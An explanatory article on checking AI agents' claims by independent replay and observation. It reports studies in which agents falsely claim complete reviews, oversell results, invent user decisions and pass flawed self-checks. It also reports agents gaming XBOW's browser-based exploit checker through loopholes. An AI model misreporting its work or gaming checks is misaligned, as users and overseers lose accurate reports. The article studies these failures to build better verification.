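# Checking AI agents' claims by having an independent party observe the effect

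## What an independent replay consists of

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files, browse websites and send messages. When it finishes, it usually reports what it achieved, for example that it found a security flaw, fixed a bug, proved a theorem or sent a payment. This report comes from the same system that did the work, and it can be wrong even without any intent to deceive. In an independent check, another party repeats the claimed step, or looks for its effect, from a place the agent does not control. That party can be a person, a program or another organisation's server. The idea is much older than AI. Financial auditors ask third parties to confirm entries in a company's books, and scientists repeat one another's experiments.

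In security testing, an agent may report that it can make a website hand over a private file. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 conference talk about work at the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that wrongly appeared to confirm such a flaw. The agent ran a command and got a password file back, but because of a quoting mistake in the command, the file came from the agent's own machine. To prevent such errors, XBOW hides a random string, too long to guess, in a file on the target server before the agent starts. The agent must return that string, and code that uses no AI checks the answer.

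A full check has five parts. The *claim* is that an outsider can make this server return a private file. The *evidence* is what the agent submits to support the claim, which may be just the string or the string and the web request that fetched it. In the *replay*, someone else sends that request again, ideally to a fresh copy of the server holding a new string, to see whether the effect recurs. The *observer* is a person or program, other than the agent, that detects the effect. The *verdict* is the conclusion of the checker, which is the code or person that interprets the observation.

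The simplest version omits the replay and accepts a returned string as evidence, since an agent could hardly have guessed it. But an agent can return a genuine string even when the flaw it claims does not exist. Dolan-Gavitt advises changing the default passwords on target applications, because agents otherwise "solve" many of them by logging in as administrator. An observer who replayed the request without the password would notice that the claimed flaw does not exist.

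The wording of the claim also matters. Some home storage devices deliberately let users read every file, so a returned string there shows that the file was read, but not whether anyone meant to restrict access to it. A claim such as "Our agent is safe" would not meet the standard in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which asks for four things in writing before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

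### Four questions about the vantage point

An observer's vantage point is what it can see and reach: its machine, account, network position, data and secrets. The answers to four questions determine it, and a check can do well on one question but badly on another.

An independent party has to run the step. In the password-file case, the agent ran the command and read the output itself, so there was no independent check to catch its mistake. The replay also has to start from where the claim places the attacker. If the claim is about outsiders, a request sent from inside the server's own network does not test it.

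An independent replay depends on who holds the secret or the reference answer, because a returned string is weak evidence if the agent could have found it elsewhere. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent edited a website to win more signups, while a separate program simulated the visitors and counted how many signed up. The two ran on networks with no route between them. At the start of each run, a trusted machine fetched a secret string from the simulator's side to prove that the server was up. The agent's side then tried to fetch the same string from its exact address. Measurement began only if the first fetch succeeded and the second failed.

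The record is usually written by the harness, the code that runs the agent and calls tools on its behalf. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A common proposal is to add a hash chain to the log, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits can be detected. Dai and colleagues added such a chain to one harness and made the harness write false records from the start, leaving out a model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 more. The chain verified on all 28 because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

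They then kept a second ledger outside the harness, at the points where it calls the model and acts on its environment, and compared the two accounts. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 clean ones. It also revealed an unplanted fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, which had left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records on 19 of 28 runs. Zhao argues more generally that if only the agent and the team running it write the log, a run with one forbidden action left out can look exactly like an honest run, and no rule based only on that log can distinguish them.

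The agent should not be able to alter the evidence used to check its claim. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this requirement strictly to a network control that should stop a test environment from reaching the internet. A verifier examines separately collected network traffic to see whether the control blocked a test connection, and neither the agents nor the control may change that evidence or the criteria. Agents can also mislead a checker without hostile intent, because they write summaries and status files as they work, and a careless checker may read one of those instead of the thing the user asked for. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, therefore makes its final check find the actual file or database named in the task and rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made.

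A replay can be only partly independent. For example, someone other than the agent may run a software test suite on a clean machine, but if the agent could edit the test files beforehand, the result still depends partly on the agent's own word.

### Repeating, observing and asking for an opinion

In a replay, the checker tries to make the claimed effect happen again. For example, an agent might claim that text typed into a website reaches the database as a command, a flaw known as SQL injection. XBOW's checker requires the agent to supply two web requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. The checker sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time. The agent can adapt the requests to the site's quirks, but it doesn't control the timing measurement.

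This works because a web request is fixed and anyone can send it. A language model's output is harder to reproduce. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, a proposal for a standard record of agents' claims, points out that commercial models do not return identical text even with randomness set to zero and a fixed seed, partly because of how the hardware batches arithmetic and partly because providers update models silently. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which checks results from simulated markets, therefore replays everything from the script onward for scripted sellers, but for sellers driven by a language model it starts from the text the model produced and recomputes what followed. So a replay typically tests what the agent handed over and provides little evidence of how the agent arrived at it.

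An observer can check a lasting effect without a second run by looking where the effect should be. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for computer-using agents, the task called for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other automated judges passed the run, but the verifier read the machine's media store afterwards and refuted the claim. The final check in *StateAct* is similar. It receives the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's plan, history or reasons for stopping. It reads, for example, the calendar's stored entries or the formulas in a saved spreadsheet.

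Observation suits actions that nobody wants repeated, such as payments, but it is weaker at establishing who or what caused the effect. Zhao constructs an example in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record confirms that the fourth email was sent but doesn't establish who sent it.

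Asking a second model to read the transcript and judge whether the work looks finished is different from a replay, although people often call both verification. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this kind of judging on customer-service tasks where the database shows what happened. Five judge models under five kinds of prompt had to tell real successes from false ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges relied on confident closing language, which the agents produced whether or not anything had changed in the database.

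To test whether a better judge would solve the problem, Park and Choi kept the agent the same and changed only what its evaluator could see. Their strong judge read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, under instructions to reject by default. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted had made signups worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where success was visible in the files, the same judge's false acceptances fell to zero. The experiment was a small pilot with simulated visitors, and the evaluator that read the signup counts was right by construction, since those counts also defined success. Still, lack of ability alone does not easily explain the difference between the judge's two results.

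A model can still be an observer, provided it can look at the world and not only at the agent's account of it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the same point about multi-agent systems, where a critic that reads the same misleading context as the agent does not count as an external verifier. Even two observers with separate access can share an error.

### Why a verdict needs three values

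If the replayed request returns an error message instead of the hidden string, the claim may be false, but it may also be that the server never started, someone forgot to plant the string, or a firewall blocked the observer. A checker with only two verdicts, "confirmed" and "refuted", would have to mark the claim refuted in all of these cases. It needs a third verdict, "undecided", for cases where the check itself did not work or the evidence is missing.

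Software testers adopted this distinction long before language models. POSIX 1003.3, a standard for test frameworks, separates PASS and FAIL from UNRESOLVED, which covers indeterminate results that a person must review. The manual for DejaGnu, a test framework from the GNU project, adds that a test that never ran must be reported as UNRESOLVED rather than left out of the results. Recent proposals for agents use the same scheme. Kadaboina uses VERIFIED, REJECTED and UNVERIFIABLE, and Zhao uses SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED and UNDECIDABLE.

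In Zhao's email example, company policy requires a person's approval before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. For one email, the approval server's log is complete and contains no approval, which contradicts the claim that every email complied. For another, a storage migration destroyed the relevant hour of the log, so an approval may have been given but its record lost. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate fault and leave that email undecided.

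A third verdict does not help when a check runs without errors but tests for the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a popular set of bug-fixing tasks, in which automated tests grade each solution. The audit covered 27.6% of the tasks, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a related set, SWE-bench Pro, are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests cover too little and pass incomplete fixes. When an over-strict test rejects a correct solution, the result is an ordinary FAIL, and nothing in the output indicates that the verdict may be wrong.

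Breakdowns in the setup are easier to catch. The observer can first try the check on a case with a known answer, as Park and Choi did when their trusted machine fetched the secret string before the agent's side tried. A later failure to fetch the string is then evidence against the agent's claim. Even so, if the submitted request returns nothing, the observer has refuted only the claim that *this request* reads the file, and the server may still have the flaw.

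### How many accepted claims are true

How far to trust a confirmed claim depends on the checker and also on how many claims were true to begin with. Let p be the share of an agent's claims that are true, s the rate at which the checker accepts true claims, and f the rate at which it accepts false ones. True and accepted claims then make up sp of the total, and false but accepted claims make up f(1 − p). The share of accepted claims that are true is

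sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

An agent searching for something rare might make claims that are true 2% of the time. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 would then be true and 9,800 false. The table compares a self-check, which the agent runs and interprets itself, with an independent replay. The rates are illustrative.

| | Self-check | Independent replay |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (s) | 90% | 70% |
| False claims accepted (f) | 10% | 0.1% |
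| Accepted and true | 180 | 140 |
| Accepted and false | 980 | about 10 |
| True claims rejected | 20 | 60 |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | about 16% | about 93% |

The self-check accepts more than five false reports for every true one, even though it looks respectable in isolation. If it accepted every true claim, the share of accepted reports that are true would still rise only to about 17%. Nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering f, the fraction of false claims accepted, because false claims outnumber true ones by 49 to 1 and accepting even a few percent of them yields more false reports than true ones. Dolan-Gavitt uses a medical version of the same arithmetic to explain why language models flood security teams with false reports: if a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is 99% accurate, a positive result means only about a 1% chance of having the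 disease.

The replay is more precise, but it loses 60 true claims instead of 20. The designer of a check can to some extent choose how to balance precision against lost true claims. To test whether an agent can read any file on a server, Dolan-Gavitt explains, a checker might ask for one request that returns the server's password file, which lets more false claims through. Or it might ask for a script that takes any filename and returns that file, which rejects more real flaws. A team that wants a short list worth acting on will probably prefer the script, while a team that must not miss a flaw may accept the longer list and the work of sorting it.

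The result also depends heavily on p. If half of an agent's claims were true, the same self-check would give 90% and the replay 99.9%, and the extra effort would be harder to justify for low-stakes work. If a check accepts everything, s and f are both 100%, and the formula returns p, the share the reader started with. The agent in Park and Choi's experiment claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of work, but the signup count rose in only 44% of them, and a reader could not tell from the claims which rounds those were.

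### When checking is easier than finding

Independent checks are most attractive where they take much less work than the original task. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the standard example of a sudoku, which takes a while to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet would take years, even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

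Preparation can shift the balance. Wei notes that an answer key or a thorough set of tests takes effort to create once, then makes every later check easy. A hidden string works the same way. The party making the claim can also do some of the work. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, explains that proving a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the computation can produce a certificate that others can verify quickly. Similarly, an agent makes its claim quicker to check when it submits a working request instead of explaining why the server looks vulnerable.

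Measurements on language models mostly show the same pattern. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models needed to find obscure facts online and to check proposed answers. Checking took fewer calls on most tasks, and the gap grew with difficulty. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models judge the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, with human annotators as the reference. With few exceptions, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A judge that approved every step would score exactly the share it had written correctly, so only the margin above that share is evidence of skill at checking.

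Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why with a dartboard, which is easier to hit the bigger it is, though its exact edge may be hard to draw. An agent needs only one correct answer, but the checker has to judge any answer it receives. In the extreme case, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. In practice, a checker can often avoid this problem by rejecting anything it cannot easily confirm and asking for a plainer version. That keeps f low but also lowers s, the same trade-off as in the table.

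Claims that something never happens are the hardest to confirm. One working request shows that a server has a flaw, but showing that it has no such flaw means ruling out every request. Cook notes that certifying the absence of a solution is usually harder than exhibiting one, though such certificates sometimes exist. Zhao finds the same imbalance in records of conduct. A single unapproved email refutes the claim that a person approved every email, while confirming the claim takes a record that would show any exception. "The bug is gone" is also hard to confirm, because an observer can replay a thousand inputs that used to crash the program, see no crash, and still not know whether another input would cause one.

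## How often agents' own reports and checks are wrong

An agent's report can be wrong because it misdescribes the work, for example by claiming work on a file the agent never opened. It can also be wrong because the agent checked its work and the check missed an error. A record of the agent's actions will show that the agent never opened the file. But if the agent ran tests that were too weak to catch an error, the record will match the report, so an observer has to examine the result itself.

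### Reports that misdescribe the work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured misdescription with OverclaimBench, a set of five review jobs. The jobs are a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, a release decision on payments software, a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off, and a planning brief from a software team's backlog. Each involves between 100 and 519 files, few enough for the commercial models to take in whole. The prompt asks the agent for a short brief and an account of how it scoped its review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the jobs, leaving 1,140 runs.

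A program then searched the record of each run for text from every file, and counted a file as read if it found even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. For those runs, a language model judge compared the agent's report with the list of unread files. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the unread files in another 27.5%. In total, agents misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for the best model to 96% for the worst.

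In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported reading all 240 in full. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had done so, but it had opened only 136 of them. In another run, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest unread group as the main gap.

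Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each job and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to find them.

| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

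Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened everything. The figures pool all five jobs, so some of that difference may come from the mix of jobs. But reading clearly mattered. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted leaving something unread missed the most, though their users at least knew the review was partial.

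More thorough work led to fewer misleading reports, but it did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, helper agents that take on part of the reading. Agents left 342 of 600 reviews incomplete without subagents and 195 of 600 with them. However, the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user was higher with subagents, at 93.8% compared with 80.7%. Together, these figures imply that agents misled the user in about 46% of all runs without subagents and about 31% with them.

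These rates come from demanding jobs that Smyth and colleagues designed partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the incomplete runs, but a consistent verdict could still be wrong. A transcript also can't show intent. An agent may have lost track of what it read, or training may have rewarded it for sounding finished. Smyth and colleagues discuss the second explanation but did not test it.

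The best figures for ordinary use come from Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used a model judge to look for "overselling" in real coding sessions. Overselling means giving the user a better picture than the transcript supports, including claiming that something works without having tried it. The judge found it in 34.7% of 4,788 public sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work, and rated 1.8% and 0.1% as severe. In one severe case, an agent's tool for questioning the user was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a specific decision for each and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The sixfold gap between public and Transluce sessions suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what.

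### Completion claims compared with the result

An observer who looks only at the final result catches the failure whether the agent misreported its work or didn't check it, but often can't tell which happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the user didn't get the change they had asked for, regardless of which failure occurred.

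Advani also counted how often customer-service agents claimed success when the database showed failure. They did so in just under half of failed runs on airline and retail tasks, or about a tenth of all runs on those tasks. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the service, they did so in only 3% of failed runs. A second observer may discourage false claims, but Advani cautions that the telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

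*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) tested how much observation helps by comparing rules for accepting a task as complete. Over 56 trials, accepting the agent's word produced 21 false completions. Checking the system's state when the agent reported completion produced one, because a state can be right at that moment and wrong soon after. Watching the state until the deadline produced none, but the other rules were judged against this one, so its count had to be zero.

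Users can't easily correct for unreliable reports by discounting them all at the same rate, because reliability varies with the agent and with what it reports. *CURA* (2026) ran two computer-use agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent's claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, and the weaker agent's 44.9%. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, and the stronger one never did, although it failed on dozens of tasks. Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the record of their work. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

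Evidence from live systems is thinner. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked ten code fixes that a coordinating agent had announced on their platform, and failed to confirm four of them at the stated location. Two were in a different file, one was in a different directory, and for the fourth they couldn't reproduce their own negative verdict. The study shows that announcements can give the wrong location, but it contains no clear case of a fix that didn't exist. Lei and Lei also operate the agent, did the checking themselves, and read the code without running it.

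### Checks that miss the error

To find out whether an agent's check was right, an observer has to know the state of the work at the moment of the check. The final grade is not enough, because the agent may have repaired or broken its solution afterwards. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, solved this with a replay. They studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer, using ten models on 89 tasks from a benchmark called TerminalBench 2.1, with three runs of each task. (They then used their findings to train agents to check their work better.)

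Three model judges first read the record of each run and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution, right or wrong. They also labelled the outcome of the agent's first round of checks on that solution as an error, no error or no usable result. A program then started a fresh copy of the task's environment and repeated the agent's recorded commands up to the marked point. The benchmark's official evaluator graded the result, and Luo and colleagues compared this grade with the judges' label.

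In one run, an agent had to complete a formal proof that the order of addition doesn't matter. It wrote a full proof, but the replay showed that the evaluator would have rejected it. The agent then ran the proof-checking program itself, got an error message, corrected the faulty step and passed. Luo and colleagues count this as a detected and repaired error.

Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, but the checks exposed an error in only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Solutions were wrong 92.65% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 51.52% of the time when it found none. Agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Self-checking was still worth doing, since the share of correct solutions rose from 31.93% at the first complete attempt to 57.34% at the end.

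### Why "I found an error" is better evidence than "I found none"

Based on the averages from Luo and colleagues, about 319 of 1,000 first solutions would be right and 681 wrong. Their checks passed 90.25% of the right solutions.

| | Check finds no error | Check finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | 288 | 31 |
| Solution is wrong | 263 | 418 |

Of the 449 solutions with a reported error, 418 (93%) are wrong. Of the 551 that passed, 288 (52%) are right. These percentages differ slightly from the published ones because Luo and colleagues averaged the per-model rates and because the table leaves out the few checks with no usable result. The checks accepted about 39% of false claims, far more than the 10% assumed for a self-check in the previous section's formula.

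Part of the explanation is that a single crash reveals an error, while a pass covers only the tests the agent thought to run, as described in the previous section. If the agent misunderstood the task, its tests may repeat the misunderstanding. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions of engineering code and found that in 28.5% of them the code and the agent's reference calculation shared an unvalidated assumption or error.

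The other part is that most first solutions were wrong, so the base rate, p in the previous section's formula, was low. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, got only 12% of first solutions right. Its error reports were correct 98.69% of the time and its passes 29.75%. GPT-5.5 got 49% right at first, and its error reports were correct 86.93% of the time and its passes 64.21%. If an agent got 90% of its first solutions right and its checks kept the average rates above, a pass would be correct about 96% of the time and an error report only about 41%. Error reports are still stronger evidence than passes on a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, though by less. An error report was about 6.3 times as likely for a wrong solution as for a right one, while a pass was about 2.3 times as likely for a right solution as for a wrong one.

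The way the judges labelled the checks also affects these numbers. A narrow check, such as confirming that a file exists, counted as a pass, which makes passes look weaker than an agent's considered verdict might be. An error visible in the output counted as detected even if the agent overlooked it, which inflates the detection rate. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three judges got all their labels right in 77% to 87% of cases. Luo and colleagues took a majority vote to reduce the errors. All ten models ran inside the same harness, which didn't tell agents to check their work, but another harness might change how often they check and how well.

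Other studies also found that passing self-checks are weak evidence of success. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts at changing existing software. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run had passed and it claimed success. In about half of these cases, the passing run was the project's own test suite, so weak tests written by the agent can't explain all of the false claims.

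The evidence on failing self-checks is less consistent. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents extend software in stages and graded each stage with held-out tests. When agents ended a stage with their own tests passing, the work passed the held-out tests 52.7% of the time, close to the figure from Luo and colleagues. But within the same tasks and stages, work that ended on a failing self-test did almost as well as work that ended on a passing one (47.9% against 52.9%). The results may differ because Luo and colleagues used the first round of checks, while *FeatureArc* used the last test before the agent stopped, by which time the agent may already have fixed the failures that mattered.

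Self-checks can also do well on easier work. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a strong agent with precise specifications produced programs that passed every hidden test suite. But when the experimenters inserted a fault in how one service tied requests to users, the agent's own tests all passed, while an independent verifier caught the fault.

A fresh copy of the same model is still too optimistic when it reviews the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models estimate the chance that a finished bug fix was correct, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The GPT reviewer estimated 73% on average when 35% of the fixes passed, the Gemini reviewer 77% when 22% passed, and the Claude reviewer 61% when 27% passed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so some of the failed fixes may have been correct.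 But even if every broken task had rejected a correct fix, the reviewers would still have been too confident.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the fix was correct, lowered its estimates that fixes were correct. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a fix that failed an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field and gave it 25%. For the GPT model, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad fixes by about the same amount, so the reviewer got no better at telling them apart. The Gemini and Claude reviewers lowered their estimates more for bad fixes, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

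## Confirming security exploits

In software security, people who never used an AI agent often have to deal with its unreliable vulnerability reports. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent. An agent can describe a plausible one in minutes, but the software's maintainers may need days to find out whether it exists. An exploit, which is an input or script that takes advantage of the vulnerability, shortens that work because someone other than the agent can run it and look for its effect on the target.

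### What unconfirmed reports cost

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on phones, cars and servers all over the world. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explained how seven experienced maintainers dealt with three or four security reports a week. They dismissed most of them quickly, but assessing a report could take anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

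The curl project used to run a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. It ended the payments in January 2026. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) blames a stream of AI-generated reports, about a fifth of the total, that were fluent and plausible but included no working proof. At the same time, curl moved its reporting to a different website. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that this was a mistake and that the project moved back in March, without resuming the payments.

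The bad reports lacked evidence that a maintainer could test. AI use does not fully explain their poor quality, since by May Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, was describing a high volume of high-quality reports from researchers who used AI extensively.

### Checks with and without the target's help

The checks XBOW used in 2025 differ mainly in how much the target has to cooperate. With full cooperation, the tester plants random strings on the target, and Dolan-Gavitt describes three places where a program can plant them automatically. A string in a file outside the folders the website serves tests whether an attacker can read private files or run commands. A string in the database tests whether an attacker can read the database. A string on an extra web server, reachable only from the target's internal network, tests whether an attacker can make the target fetch internal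 pages for them. XBOW's agent found this last kind of flaw in Apache Druid, a database system.

Other secrets have to be planted by a person who knows what the application should keep private. A tester might put a string in another user's private profile or on a page for administrators, and then give the agent an ordinary account. XBOW used this method to find a permissions flaw in Redmine, a project management system.

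Bug bounty hunters usually can't change the target, so they need checks that work on it as it is. One such check is for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in other visitors' browsers as if it came from the website. The agent submits a link, along with login data if the flaw needs it. Ordinary code then opens the link in a clean browser and looks for a pop-up message on a page from the target site. A similar check for unwanted redirects confirms that a link starts at the target site and ends at a domain that XBOW chose.

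To confirm a cache poisoning exploit, the checker tests whether an attacker can make a site store an error page and serve it to later visitors. It first sends the normal request ten times to learn what the site usually returns. It then sends the agent's altered request, which should produce an error, and repeats the normal request, which should now return the stored error. A random marker in the requests keeps real visitors from getting the error page.

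The timed database requests described in the first section also need no planted secret. Requesting two different delays makes a slow server less likely to be mistaken for a successful exploit. Timing is still weaker evidence than a secret string, because servers slow down for many reasons and an agent is very unlikely to produce the string without reading it. Dolan-Gavitt rates database and file checks without planted secrets as somewhat more prone to false positives.

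XBOW applied its checks to software from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs called images. Because XBOW ran its own copies, it could plant secrets without asking permission. It started with about 25 million repositories, used popularity data and a language model to select realistic web applications, and attacked each selected image 100 times for each of up to four types of flaw.

By the time of Dolan-Gavitt's talk, XBOW had sent reports of 174 vulnerabilities from these images, whether or not maintainers accepted them, and CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, had issued 22 identifiers. About 650 more issues were waiting to be reported, because finding maintainers and sending reports was the hardest part to automate. XBOW's agent also topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, with 285 reported vulnerabilities, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven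 pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

### How agents got past the browser check

Of the 174 reported flaws, 46% were a form of cross-site scripting, which means much of the result depends on the browser check. Dolan-Gavitt gives three examples of agents passing that check without finding a real flaw.

One loophole arose because XBOW had forgotten to check what kind of link the agent submitted. Some links contain code instead of an address, and these can produce a pop-up whether or not the target has a flaw. In another case, XBOW had switched off the browser's same-origin policy, which stops one website from interfering with another. An agent worked out that it could then rewrite the browser's history, presumably to make a page from elsewhere look like the target's. The third loophole arose because XBOW also accepted a message in the browser's log, since firewalls sometimes block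 pop-ups. An agent found a way to pass that check too.

XBOW could close each of these loopholes once it knew about them, but an agent can produce a pop-up by itself, so the checker has to rule out every way of producing one that doesn't involve the flaw. If the checker plants a secret instead, the agent has to return information that it doesn't already have. A standard random identifier has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so the agent has almost no chance of guessing it, and the designer only has to rule out ways the agent could get the secret without exploiting the flaw.

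XBOW's customer guide, *Validate results with canary tokens*, advises keeping secrets out of logs, error messages and any source code customers share, and replacing them after each test. This reduces the chance that an agent obtains a secret without the exploit it claims to have found. The system that runs the test receives only the secret's location and its fingerprint, a code that is easy to compute from the secret but infeasible to reverse if the secret is random. The system can therefore recognise the right answer without holding the secret.

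XBOW also has customers confirm that each secret is in place before the test begins. However, one of the guide's examples of a secret in a custom location is an administrator's email address instead of a random string. An agent might guess such an address from the pattern of other addresses, which would remove most of the method's advantage.

### A checker on a separate machine

Ulysses, a system that Oke and colleagues published in October 2026, extends this approach to more kinds of effects. The agent works on one machine. The target application and the checker run on another, along with two listeners, small programs that wait for incoming connections.

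The agent can read the application's source code and send requests to the target, but it has no direct access to the target's files, database or operating system. Network rules block the agent's machine from reaching the listeners, so any connection the listeners receive must have come from the target's side. An agent that ran a command on its own machine by mistake, as XBOW's did in the password-file example, would not trigger a listener.

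The checker covers eight types of effect.

| Claimed effect | What the agent submits or causes | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a private file | The file's contents | Do they match the planted secret? |
| Creating a file | The file's path | Does the expected file exist on the target? |
| Reading the database | Values from the database | Do they match a row chosen for the test? |
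| Changing the database | The new value | Does the chosen row now hold it? |
| Bypassing the login | A session token | Is it valid under the server's secret key? |
| Gaining administrator rights | An administrator's session token | Does it open an administrators-only page? |
| Sending data out | A connection carrying data | Did the planted data reach the listener? |
| Running commands | A connection that gives control of the target | Did it reach the listener? |

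In each round of a Ulysses run, a planning agent proposes attacks, other agents try them in parallel, and another agent summarises the results for the next round. When an attack seems to work, the agent that tried it submits its evidence. The checker can give the reason a submission failed, such as a login token that names the wrong user, but it doesn't reveal the planted value. This feedback helps the agent improve, though repeated submissions carry risks that a later section covers. Once the checker confirms an effect, another agent writes a script that reproduces the attack from the beginning, and Oke and colleagues rerun it on the target.

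One of their published scripts shows why an independent party has to check whether an exploit worked. The script is meant to make the target connect to a listener, but it tests for success by looking at the web page the target returns. It reports failure for one particular error message and success for any other response, including unrecognised errors. Anyone relying on the script's output could easily accept a failed attack as successful, but the listener would have received no connection.

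### What "1.000 by construction" means

Oke and colleagues measured how well agents judge their own exploits by scoring them on 339 small artificial web pages, 129 of which were vulnerable. Precision is the share of an agent's claimed exploits that were real. A simple agent that worked through one idea at a time had a precision of 0.193, while an agent that explored several ideas in parallel reached 0.422. These figures pool results from three language models, each starting from the findings of two different scanners. With the checker, precision was 1.000 "by construction".

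Calling all 339 pages vulnerable would have been right 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the simple agent. The agent's figure probably counts failed exploits as wrong even when the page was vulnerable. If so, it measures how well agents recognise a successful attack more than how well they recognise vulnerable code.

Ulysses discards every exploit that the checker hasn't confirmed, so if an exploit counts as real whenever the checker confirms it, precision has to be 1.000. The figure therefore doesn't measure the checker's accuracy, and a checker with a loophole like those in XBOW's browser check would get the same score. To estimate how often the checker accepts false exploits, someone would have to judge the confirmed exploits by another method.

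Oke and colleagues did some of this in a second test, on 25 real web applications with published security advisories. They inspected every script by hand and reran it. When the agent received facts from the advisory, such as the type of flaw and the affected component, Ulysses produced confirmed exploits for 10 of the 25. Four of those advisories previously had no working exploit. Ulysses succeeded on 4 applications with no information about the flaw, and on 3 with a list of findings from an automated scanner. They ran each condition only once per application, so small differences such as 4 against 3 mean little.

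Precision also doesn't measure missed flaws. All 25 applications had a known vulnerability, so even in the best condition Ulysses failed to prove 15 true claims. Oke and colleagues attribute this mostly to the difficulty of locating the flaw. In one application, the agent without the advisory found the vulnerable code, but a protective component used elsewhere in the program misled it, and it never established that an attacker could reach the flaw. So when Ulysses produces no exploit, the right verdict on the claim is usually "undecided".

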